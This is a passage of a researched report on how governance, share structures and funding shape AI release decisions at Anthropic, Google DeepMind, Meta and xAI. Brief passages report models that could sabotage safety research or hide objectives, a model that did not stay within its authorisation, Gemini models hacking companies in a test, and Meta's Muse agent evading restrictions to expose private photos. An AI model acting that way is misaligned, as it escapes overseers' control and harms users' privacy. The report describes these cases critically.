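Anthropic also put 846.8 million non-voting Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund. At $83 a share, they were worth about $70 billion. The fund has more to spend on good causes when the share price rises, as the OpenAI Foundation does, but it cannot appoint anyone, which the Foundation can.

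### Who fills the seventh seat

Press accounts differ on how many directors the trust controls. The Tech Portal reported that the trust elects four of the seven. According to the Associated Press article in Boston 25 News, the trust elects three directors by itself, and the other shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority, elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, but that director can join or leave only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the AP expected the founders to control.

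Both accounts can be right if the seventh seat is a Class T seat with a condition attached. Anthropic wrote on the cover of its prospectus that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the Class T directors, who together form a majority. Four of seven seats is a majority, and the word "generally" allows for an exception. Most likely, nobody can take any of the four seats without the trust's support, but the trust can fill and empty only three of them alone, and that smaller number is the one that matters in a dispute.

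Under Nasdaq's rules, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" because the trust elects a majority of its board, and controlled companies need not have an independent nominating committee. The Standard reported that Anthropic used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. The trust needs the committee's consent to fill the seat that gives it its majority, so the exemption gives a founder a say over that seat.

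The trust had four trustees and one vacant seat when Anthropic filed. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chaired it. The others were Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who had joined that month.

### A campaign for faster releases

If Anthropic postponed a model for three months to test it, an investment fund might buy billions of dollars of Class A shares to campaign for shorter tests. The fund could put a resolution to shareholders and propose its own candidates for the board. If the founders opposed it, it would lose both votes even with the support of every other Class A holder, because the founders have 50.1% of the votes before counting their ordinary shares. The fund could not vote on the trust's directors.

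Buying the company would be no easier. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that its structure could obstruct an unwanted merger or tender offer, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. If Amazon sold its Class N shares to the fund, they would become voting Class A shares, but all Class A shares together would still carry only 49.9% of the vote.

The fund's best chance would be to divide the founders. If three favoured shorter tests, three opposed them and one abstained, the Class F share would follow the public vote and the fund could win up to three board seats, but those directors would still need a fourth vote. Otherwise the fund could sell its shares and hope that a lower price worried the founders and staff. Shareholders who wanted longer tests would face the same obstacles.

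### A dispute between founders and trustees

Suppose the founders want to release a model but the trustees think its safeguards are inadequate. The trustees cannot order a delay. They also cannot dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, because they can act only through the board, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They could replace their three directors with people who would vote to wait, but the founders could elect three who would vote to release.

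The seventh director would cast the deciding vote. The trustees could not remove this person without the committee's consent, and the founders could not install a successor whom the trust had not nominated. If the seventh director sided with the trustees, the board could hold the model back by four votes to three, and could also dismiss Amodei. If the seat were empty, the board could tie. A tied vote normally defeats a motion, so a motion to stop the release would fail, and the release would go ahead if management did not need the board's approval. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that the board had a vacancy in September, so this is a realistic possibility.

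The founders and employees together may also be able to overrule the trustees. This is Mowshowitz's interpretation, based on a careful reading of the full prospectus. The employees' Class E shares make it plausible, and Business Standard had reported that these shares would act as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. But the cover of the prospectus limits Class E to "certain limited matters" without naming them. The public descriptions of Class E are consistent with Mowshowitz's interpretation but do not confirm it.

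The listing also affects the rule, described by Gioino, that lets a supermajority of investors end the trust. If the rule survives and all votes count towards the supermajority, investors now need the founders' support to use it. At a hypothetical threshold of 75%, the founders would need about half of the Class A votes as well as their own 50.1%. The new share classes would then have shifted the power to remove the trustees from investors towards the founders, whom the trustees are meant to check. The trustees could not rely on employees to protect them either, given that nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board in November 2023.

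### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warned investors that its public purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even if that hurt the share price in the near term, NDTV Profit reported. It went further in a passage quoted by The Straits Times, saying its decisions might conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests". Anthropic did not promise that caution would be profitable in the end, which is how companies often defend it. The warning does not require Anthropic to postpone a model, but a shareholder who later complains about a postponement will find it hard to claim surprise.

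About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus deal with risks, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company shared this concern. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the losses from a catastrophe, leaving other people to bear the rest.

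Nolan thought these might be the wildest risk disclosures any company had made before a listing. Mowshowitz thought they were too mild, because Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated controlling AI mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. Nolan was comparing the disclosures with those of other companies, few of which tell investors that their industry might end humanity, while Mowshowitz was comparing them with the size of that risk, which Dario Amodei has publicly put at between 10% and 25%. Risk disclosures also protect a company from lawsuits, so they are weak evidence of what it will do.

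Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus identifies "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, as the core of Anthropic's business. By his account, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. It also warned them that its models already did a growing part of its research, "including our safety research", and that a model with the wrong aims could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in its successors. Anthropic expected that it might become less able to measure whether its models were safe, because models had become better at hiding their objectives. Its growth therefore depends on a method that could make its safety tests less reliable. In the delay model, each month of testing would then remove less risk while the possible harm grew.

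Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators working inside the company regardless of what its rivals did, but that it did not offer to slow down alone. New shareholders had no reason to expect a unilateral pause, though Anthropic had not ruled one out.

A refusal on principle was still causing Anthropic trouble. The company won in court against the Pentagon in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the supply-chain designation in September. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case and told investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however it ended, Nolan reported.

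### The sale

Anthropic set a price range of $70 to $78 a share on 10 November and planned to sell 825 million shares. Strong demand let it raise both, and on 18 November Anthropic (2026) announced a sale of 980 million shares at $83 each. The banks handling the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million, bringing the total to 1.127 billion, as Anthropic (2026) confirmed when the offering closed two days later.

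Google, Microsoft and five chipmakers (Advanced Micro Devices, Broadcom, Micron, Nvidia and an arm of Taiwan's TSMC) bought Class N shares at the same price in a private sale. Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026) gives the final proceeds, before fees.

| Part of the sale | Shares | Gross proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Public offering, sold by Anthropic | 1.103 billion | $91.6 billion |
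| Public offering, sold by existing holders | 23.6 million | About $2 billion |
| Private sale of Class N shares | 313 million | About $26 billion |
| Total | 1.44 billion | $119.5 billion |

Many reports give lower totals, $81.3 billion for the public offering and $107.3 billion overall, because they leave out the banks' option. The existing holders who sold were the seven founders, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Their sales averaged about $280 million each.

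Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. The Nasdaq index fell 2.3% the same day, and the close valued the company at nearly $1.3 trillion, according to NDTV's *Anthropic IPO Raises $81.3 Billion*. The shares closed at $87.64 the following Monday and slipped to about $82, below the offer price, before the market opened on Tuesday, according to Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock Slips Below IPO Price In Premarket*.

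Investors could have bought the shares without approving of the governance. The research firm Intropic estimated that index-tracking funds would buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Such funds buy what is in the index, regardless of a company's governance. Other investors may have feared missing a rare chance to own shares in a leading AI developer.

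### How long the cash would last

Anthropic had to pay $69.8 billion within twelve months under its contracts and leases, or about $5.8 billion a month. It held $131.8 billion on 30 September 2026, before the sale. With no income and no other costs, that money would have covered payments at this rate for between 22 and 23 months.

This figure leaves out revenue, which was about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter, nearly as much as the payments. But Anthropic also has staff and other costs, and it made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter after a profit of $974 million in the previous one. The net losses in the headlines have little bearing on runway. According to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion loss in the first half of 2026 came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, which used no cash.

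The estimate also leaves out later payments and the money from the listing. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* puts the commitments slightly higher, at over $70 billion in the next twelve months, over $450 billion by 2030 and another $450 billion by 2045. Anthropic's share of the proceeds, about $117.6 billion before fees, would bring its September cash to about $249 billion, enough for 43 months at $5.8 billion a month. But the cash would last only about 30 months if the $450 billion due by 2030 includes the first year's payments and the rest falls due evenly until the end of that year, because payments would then rise to about $9.7 billion a month from October 2027. To cover payments at that rate from sales, Anthropic would need revenue roughly 70% above its third-quarter level, before any other costs.

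On these numbers, Anthropic can easily afford a short delay. If postponing a model for three months cost it a tenth of its revenue, it would lose about $1.7 billion, less than 1% of its cash after the listing. A long stop in growth would be far more dangerous, because the payments would continue to rise. The listing has therefore made another month of testing easier to afford, but Anthropic still needs better products to sell.

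Much of the committed money goes to companies that also invested in Anthropic or compete with it. The named computing contracts total roughly $637 billion, by Kahawatungu's count, and are with companies including Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business. All committed purchases and leases total $895.4 billion. Anthropic expects to spend up to a combined $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceXAI and Nvidia, though SpaceXAI's share could be much smaller. Even so, if Anthropic held back a model for safety reasons, it would still be paying SpaceXAI, a rival developer.

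Anthropic may also borrow money. Amodei told CNBC that he hoped the company would earn an investment-grade credit rating and that it would like to use debt at some point. Borrowing would not reduce the founders' voting power, but Anthropic would owe interest on top of its other bills during a delay.

### Freedom from shareholders

The argument for the structure is that it could let a cautious decision stand even if investors objected. If delaying a model cut the share price by 30%, directors at an ordinary company might lose their seats at the next election. At Anthropic, four founders who supported the delay could keep their own directors in place, and shareholders could not remove the trust's directors. Reuters' article in The Standard describes this as insulation from investor pressure, and the voting rules support that description. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, sees another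 benefit in being listed. He told the AP that investors would ask many questions and that the company would answer them partly to win their trust. Outsiders might then learn more about how Anthropic tests its models.

The objection is that the same votes would protect a reckless decision. If four founders wanted to shorten the tests, investors who feared a catastrophe could not stop them. Gadinis thinks the trust can only partly hold Anthropic to account, because it "cannot determine the everyday decisions" and may be unable to remove a majority of the board. Anthropic warned that the interests of the founders and the trust might differ from those of other shareholders.

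The listing terms take away the power that shareholders in an ordinary listed company have to force a release, but they put no comparable limit on the founders. They also don't remove financial pressure. Most of the founders' wealth is still in shares that they may be unable to sell for up to a year, and employees hold shares too. The investment bank Oppenheimer forecast revenue of $275.1 billion for 2028, about four times the third-quarter rate. If Anthropic falls short of forecasts like that, its shares will probably fall regardless of who holds the votes.

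While the founders stay united, the company's caution depends mainly on them and on the seventh director. The trust should become more powerful when the founders leave. Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic once Class F is gone, with public shareholders electing the directors whom the founders now choose. The trustees would then have to decide how much profit to give up for safety, without founders who could outvote public shareholders on their behalf.

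## Google DeepMind inside Alphabet

Anthropic's founders settled their voting rights before they sold shares to the public. DeepMind's founders also wanted a say over how others would use their technology, but they sold the whole company in 2014 and needed the new owner's agreement for anything they wanted after that.

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. Google bought it for $600 million, according to *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in the Economist's sister magazine, 1843. *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist*, a 2026 AFP article published by ETV Bharat, cites earlier reports of $650 million. The early investors made about fifty times their money and had no further say in the company.

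From then on DeepMind had a single funder and never had to raise a funding round. It reported a loss of £477 million for 2019, and its parent wrote off £1.1 billion in loans to it that year. A start-up with those losses would have needed new investors or a product, but DeepMind could spend years on AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and later won Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize.

### The ethics board and the talks on independence

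The founders attached conditions to the sale. Google promised not to use DeepMind's technology for military or surveillance purposes, Time reported in 2024, and agreed to set up an ethics board. Suleyman was the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for the board, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis. The 1843 article described a written agreement that gave the board control of any AGI DeepMind built; Anthropic's trustees have no comparable power over a model.

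Outsiders never learned whether the board could have used that power. Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk describes the board's first meeting, at SpaceX in 2015, after which Musk considered the board worthless. Musk helped found OpenAI that December. The Guardian asked DeepMind and Google several times who sat on the board. The only on-the-record answer came from Hassabis, who said in January 2016 that the board had convened and was "progressing very well", but that its discussions were confidential because it was an internal body.

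DeepMind's leaders also spent years negotiating for a more independent structure. Their proposals included a partial spin-out, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). They also proposed a legal form that nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were working on. In April 2021, Hassabis told staff that the talks were over. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021).

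Neither side publicly explained why the talks failed, but DeepMind had little to bargain with. Alphabet already owned the company, and DeepMind earned its revenue from other Alphabet businesses. OpenAI's investors, by contrast, got a new structure in 2024 and 2025 because they could withhold money. DeepMind's leaders were asking Alphabet to give up control and could offer only their willingness to stay in return.

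### The chatbots Google kept back

Google had capable chatbots well before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. It announced one called Meena in January 2020 and a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who worked on them, wanted to let the public try the technology. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that executives repeatedly refused, and at least once told them that the program did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Both researchers left in 2021 to start a chatbot company. DeepMind also had a chatbot, Sparrow, that it did not release.

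Two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its head of AI research, Jeff Dean, told staff that the company had similar technology but more to lose from mistakes, CNBC reported. People expect Google's answers to be right, and language models often invented facts. Dean said the risk to Google's reputation meant it had to move more conservatively than a small start-up.

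Pichai and Dean were describing a case where the decision-maker bears a large share of the harm (a high *s* in the delay model). But their argument applied mainly to errors that users would notice and blame on Google, not to harm to outsiders.

Google also had a financial reason to wait, though the executives did not mention it. Search advertising brought in about $162 billion in 2022, well over half of Alphabet's revenue, and a chatbot that answers a question directly leaves less room for advertisements. If a Google chatbot had replaced 2% of searches and earned nothing, Google would have lost about $3.2 billion a year, or $270 million for every month it brought the launch forward. The cost of delay, *C*, would then have been negative, so even a manager who ignored the possible harms would have waited.

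### Code red

That calculation changed once a rival offered a chatbot. If people took their questions to ChatGPT, Google would lose the advertising whether or not it released its own chatbot, and some users might never come back. Nolan (2026) recalls in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Google declared a "code red" in late 2022 because it feared for its search business.

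In January 2023 The New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI. Google also created a fast track called the "Green Lane" to speed up approval by the staff who checked whether products were fair and ethical.

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, 68 days after ChatGPT's launch. One of its promotional examples contained a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet's market value fell by about $100 billion in a day. Google still opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March, with a waiting list and the label "experiment".

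Some Google employees had objected to launching Bard. That April, Bloomberg reported that one had called Bard "worse than useless" and asked colleagues not to launch it. It also reported that Jen Gennai, who ran the responsible-innovation team, had overruled her reviewers' finding that Bard was not ready. Gennai said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who decided that a limited experiment was acceptable. In both accounts, the reviewers could not block the launch, only advise against it.

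On 20 April Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its research group in California, to avoid falling behind, as Alba and Love (2023) reported in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*. Hassabis, who had failed two years earlier to loosen Google's control of his lab, ran the combined unit, Google DeepMind, and was responsible for the models Google's products would depend on. "This is wartime," he told Mallaby that spring, according to *Book review*. Mallaby concluded that the incentives for gradualism "crumbled" once consumers took to ChatGPT.

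Alphabet made a profit of about $60 billion in 2022 and did not need revenue from Bard to pay its staff. Its funding was as secure in February 2023 as it had been a year earlier, yet it accepted more risk. Secure funding had therefore allowed Google to be cautious but had not caused it to be. OpenAI and Anthropic, funded by donors and sympathetic investors, had also held back models before ChatGPT, and both released faster afterwards. Developers with very different funding all sped up after ChatGPT's launch, as the view that stresses competition predicts.

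Funding still affected how strongly Google reacted, because ChatGPT threatened the business that paid for the lab. If Alphabet had made its money from something a chatbot could not replace, it could have taken longer to respond.

### A late model card and fewer papers

Google kept up the faster pace after its models became competitive. On 25 March 2025 it released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, Google's equivalent of a system card. A Google manager told TechCrunch that the company had tested the model for safety and would publish the card when the model became generally available. But Google opened the experimental version to free users within days, so the "experimental" label did little to limit how many people could use it. Google published a six-page card about three weeks after the launch.

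In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking a promise. At a summit in Seoul the year before, Google and other developers had agreed to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. The dispute was about when Google published its test results. Late publication does not prove that the tests were poor, but it meant that outsiders could not check them in the first weeks after the model's release.

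DeepMind was also publishing less of its research. Current and former researchers told the Financial Times in April 2025 that generative AI papers managers considered strategic now had to wait six months before publication, and that authors needed approval from more people. One said the company had blocked a paper because it made Gemini look worse than its rivals. Google's researchers had published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, in 2017, and competitors had built businesses on it. A lab funded by its parent's profits can give away research as long as the parent loses nothing by it. The new rules may have kept useful methods from rivals, but they made it harder for outsiders to learn about weaknesses in Google's models.

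### Gemini 3.5 Pro

Google previewed Gemini 3.5 Pro at its developer conference in May 2026, and Pichai said it would arrive in June. The model had missed three deadlines by August, according to Nolan. Bloomberg reported on 16 July that Google was still trying to improve the model, particularly its coding. CNA's *Google Gemini launch delayed as tech falls short of internal goals* reports Google's reply that it was testing the model with partners and was "productively engaged with the U.S. government".

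Google had added more programming examples to the training data in late June but restarted training after disappointing results, according to Business Today's *Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro delayed; Performance falls short of expectations* (2026). On Alphabet's next earnings call, Pichai came closest to giving a reason for the delay when he said Google needed to improve at coding and would need a larger base model, Gemini 4, to compete at the next frontier, as Search Engine Journal's *Pichai Says Google Needs Gemini 4 To Compete At The Frontier* (2026) reported.

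On 30 September Google confirmed, without giving a reason, that it no longer planned to release 3.5 Pro, according to The Business Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays*. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* inferred that Google had chosen to focus on Gemini 4, which fits Pichai's comments in July.

Safety may have played some part in Google's decision to shelve Gemini 3.5 Pro. Google had discussed the model's capabilities and the industry's safety standards with the US government, according to a fuller Chinese summary of Bloomberg's report, 凤凰网科技's *编程能力不达标，谷歌推迟发布旗舰大模型Gemini 3.5 Pro* (2026). OpenAI had just delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request. But Google never said that the government or its own safety tests were holding up 3.5 Pro, and the employees who spoke to Bloomberg blamed the model's performance, so the shelving is poor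 evidence of caution. By contrast, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in the same week and said openly that the model did not reliably stay within its authorisation.

Alphabet's ownership contributed to the delay in other ways. Google has to satisfy many internal groups before a launch and fit each model into Search, Maps and YouTube. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that this could slow a release. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan that in 2025 the company had been preoccupied with protecting search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while its rivals moved ahead in coding. Alphabet's main business had helped set the lab's priorities, which left the lab behind in coding a year later.

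Alphabet could withstand the mistake. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that having the best model is close to a matter of survival for OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google could do well without it. Google also has its own chips, a cloud business and products that billions of people use, and it owns part of Anthropic. Google went months without a new flagship model and did not have to find new investors.

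Alphabet had to answer to shareholders. Its shares fell by nearly 3% after Bloomberg's July report, and had fallen much further in 2023 after Bard's mistake. Managers at a listed parent therefore have reason to fear both a launch that goes visibly wrong and a delay that investors notice, but neither fear makes them test for dangers that outsiders cannot see.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google gave safety as its reason for limiting the first release of Gemini 4 Argon, which replaced 3.5 Pro as its flagship model. On 30 September it offered Argon only to vetted cybersecurity experts, through the Fairwind Program. Argon could find serious software flaws, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing such capabilities safely required "a phased approach", according to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*. Google said it would use the early testers'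 feedback to strengthen its safeguards.

Google soon lifted the restriction, releasing Argon to developers and businesses worldwide by 13 October, according to the Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Google was behind its rivals and had strong commercial reasons to hurry, but it still accepted a delay of at most two weeks in wider sales. OpenAI and Anthropic had already limited access to their strongest models, so Google was following an industry practice. The Wall Street Journal had also reported in September that Gemini models had hacked three companies during a test, which would have made an immediate general release harder to defend.

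The whole schedule was short. Google said on 21 July that Gemini 4 was still in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Ten weeks later it gave Argon to outside partners, and within twelve weeks it had released the model widely. In that time it had to finish pretraining, train the model to follow instructions, run safety tests and get feedback from early testers. By comparison, OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after its training ended.

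Google published far more about Argon than it had about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and includes tests by outside organisations. Google found that Argon was automating some parts of AI research but did not significantly speed up the whole process. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz praised Google for the report's length but found that it often focused on the wrong details and compared Argon with whichever older model made it look better. He also noted that Google could not rule out that Argon had reached several of the company's danger thresholds, so the decision to release it depended on its safeguards and on who judged them to be good enough.

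### Who can stop a Gemini release

Google's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, is the counterpart to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. It defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. When a model approaches one, staff must prepare a response, and before a general release they must argue that the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. An internal governance body then decides whether it agrees.

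The February 2025 version named three such bodies. DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviews projects against Google's AI principles, its AGI Safety Council under Shane Legg deals with extreme risks, and a compliance council belongs to Google's trust and safety department. Google employees sit on all three. These employees can delay a model if senior management accepts their judgment, but no outside trustee appoints them or protects their jobs. Google also wrote that its precautions would do much less good unless other developers adopted similar ones, which leaves Google room to relax its own.

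The reporting line from these councils to the top of Google has been shorter since August 2026. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive, and Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations as a senior vice-president reporting directly to Pichai. Hassabis became chairman of the lab and Alphabet's chief scientist. Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026) pointed out that DeepMind had not had a separate chairman before. It is therefore unclear what Hassabis could do about a release he opposed. Engineers told Nolan that the lab was gradually losing its independence. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research.

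Staff have tried to influence Google's decisions about military AI. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose, terms like those Anthropic had refused. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, asked Pichai to reconsider, and some staff in London began campaigning for a union. Google kept the contract. The promise DeepMind's founders reportedly obtained in 2014 covered the same uses, but by 2026 nobody outside Alphabet's management had the power to enforce it.

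Alphabet's board can dismiss Pichai and could order him to hold back a model. Alphabet is not a PBC, so its directors have no explicit duty to weigh the public interest, but they can still justify a delay as protection against lawsuits, regulation or damage to Google's name. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the shareholder votes through supervoting shares. They can replace the directors, and so could overrule Google's management on a release. Brin has come out of retirement to help build Gemini, and a DeepMind engineer described him to Nolan as "incredibly hands-on".

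## Meta and xAI under controlling founders

Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February 2026, can each outvote all other shareholders on his own, whereas Page and Brin must vote together to do so at Alphabet. Both men are also chief executive and chairman. Neither company has anything like Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's safety committee, so no outside safety body can overrule their decisions about a model. Meta funds an Oversight Board, but it rules on posts on Meta's social networks and has no say over AI releases.

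### Votes and money

Zuckerberg controls Meta through its Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, while Class A shares carry one. He owns nearly all the Class B shares. PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal published by an investor network, puts his share of the votes at 61% and his economic stake at roughly 13%.

Shareholders at Meta's annual meeting in May 2026, in person or by proxy, held 1.76 billion Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares, according to the company filing that Boardroom Alpha reproduces. Together, those shares carried about 5.18 billion votes. If every Class A holder had supported a proposal and Zuckerberg had opposed it, it would have received 34% of the vote. Barchart reported that every proposal from outside investors failed. One requested a report on the risks of how Meta uses data for AI, according to Quartr's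 *Meta Platforms (META) AGM 2026 summary*. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* describes investors' request that Meta move to one vote per share within about seven years, which could pass only if Zuckerberg voted for it.

Meta pays for its AI work mainly from advertising. It made a profit of $26.8 billion on revenue of $56.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026. It expected to spend more than $130 billion on chips and other infrastructure that year, compared with the $107 billion it would earn if profits continued at the first-quarter rate. It also sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025. Its shares fell about 11% in a day that month after it told investors that spending would keep rising, but Zuckerberg went ahead with the increase.

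Musk has even more votes. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put his share at 82.3% after the company's stock market listing if the banks sold all the extra shares available to them, which they did. His Class B shares also let him elect a majority of the board. Only Class B holders can remove him from his posts, so he can't be removed without his own vote, as a group of fund overseers complained in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). They put his share of the equity at 42%.

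Until it merged with SpaceX, xAI depended on outside money far more than Meta did, because it had large losses and no profitable parent. It sold shares to private investors, borrowed $5 billion in mid-2025, and took money from Musk's other companies. SpaceX agreed to invest $2 billion in 2025. Tesla later invested roughly $2 billion, and its stake became SpaceX shares after the merger, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX Just Told the SEC What Could Crash Its Stock Overnight* (2026). Investors could not outvote Musk, but until 2026 they could have refused to fund xAI.

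### From Llama to Muse

From 2023 Meta let outsiders download and modify its Llama models. In a July 2024 essay, Zuckerberg argued that open models were safer because more people could inspect them. He also pointed out that Meta, unlike its closed rivals, did not rely on selling access to models for revenue. Advertising profits let Meta give away technology that OpenAI and Anthropic had to charge for.

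Llama 4 disappointed developers when it came out in April 2025. Meta had also entered a version of the model in a popular public ranking that was different from the one people could download. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that Zuckerberg was upset and lost confidence in everyone involved. That June, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of the data-labelling company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Zuckerberg put Wang in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and tried to staff it by offering rivals' researchers very large pay packages.

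The new laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, according to Roya News' *Meta Launches New Artificial Intelligence Model Named "Muse Spark"* (2026). Meta kept the model closed. Zuckerberg had signaled this possibility in July 2025, when he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

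Meta also had a commercial reason to close its main model. It wanted a source of revenue besides advertising, and was planning to sell subscriptions to an AI agent. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reported that by September 2026 Meta was offering Muse Spark 1.3 through an interface for outside developers. A company that wants to charge for a model has little reason to let competitors run it for free. Because safety and revenue both favoured closing the model, outsiders can infer little from the decision about how Zuckerberg would choose between them.

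Whatever its motive, Meta gained more ways to limit harm by closing the model. It can correct a closed model or withdraw it from everyone, as Anthropic had to do with Claude Fable 5, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Closing the model also meant that outside researchers could not examine it directly.

In its safety framework, first published in February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing any model that posed a "critical" risk it could not reduce. Senior managers decide whether a model has reached that level. Zuckerberg can replace those managers, and he has enough votes to elect the directors who supervise him.

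### Rules for chatbots talking to minors

In August 2025, Reuters published parts of an internal Meta rulebook that allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Reuters reported that Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the document. Meta confirmed that it was genuine but called the passages about children erroneous and inconsistent with its policies. It removed them after Reuters asked about them. Two weeks later, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers or discuss self-harm with them. In January 2026, it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters.

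Investors did not require these rules, and Meta did not need the revenue. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Zuckerberg thought his staff were being too cautious with chatbots, and that he did not want to miss out as he felt he had with Snapchat and TikTok. Meta denied that he had resisted safeguards. If the Journal was right, he was worried about losing young users to competitors, much as Google was when it released Bard. Neither company waited, although both had large enough profits to do so.

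Court documents later connected Zuckerberg more directly with the decisions. In January 2026, Reuters reported on internal messages that New Mexico had filed in its lawsuit against Meta over harm to children. In them, safety staff objected to romantic chatbots for minors, and one employee wrote that Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls. Meta replied that the state had chosen the messages selectively, and that Zuckerberg had ordered staff to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users. The messages contain only colleagues' accounts of his views, but they show that staff treated his opinion as decisive.

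### Five more months for the Muse agent

Meta's clearest claim to caution is that it delayed Muse, an AI agent that runs on the Muse Spark model and can send emails, make payments and book travel for its user. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. A week later, in response to calls for an industry slowdown, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had delayed it "for several months to focus on safety and security". The delay applied to the agent but not to the model behind it, which Meta had released in April. Some reports, including ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), wrongly applied his statement to an AI model.

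Vishal Shah, Meta's vice-president for AI products, told Reuters that Meta had postponed its Muse agent in April to make it more secure. He said the extra work had allowed it to "hit the minimum bar". The additions included a second agent that watches what Muse plans to do and sometimes makes it ask for permission, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026). Meta employees were still reporting serious flaws in the week of the launch. One said that Muse had got around its restrictions and exposed private photos when asked to identify toys in pictures of a child's birthday party.

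Later, some employees received bank balances that were not theirs and feared that Muse was mixing up accounts. Others found that on Android phones, Muse could read notifications by default, including those from the encrypted messaging service Signal. Meta called these "isolated incidents" and said the agent had made up the information in many of the apparent mix-ups, according to The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*. By then, people had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times.

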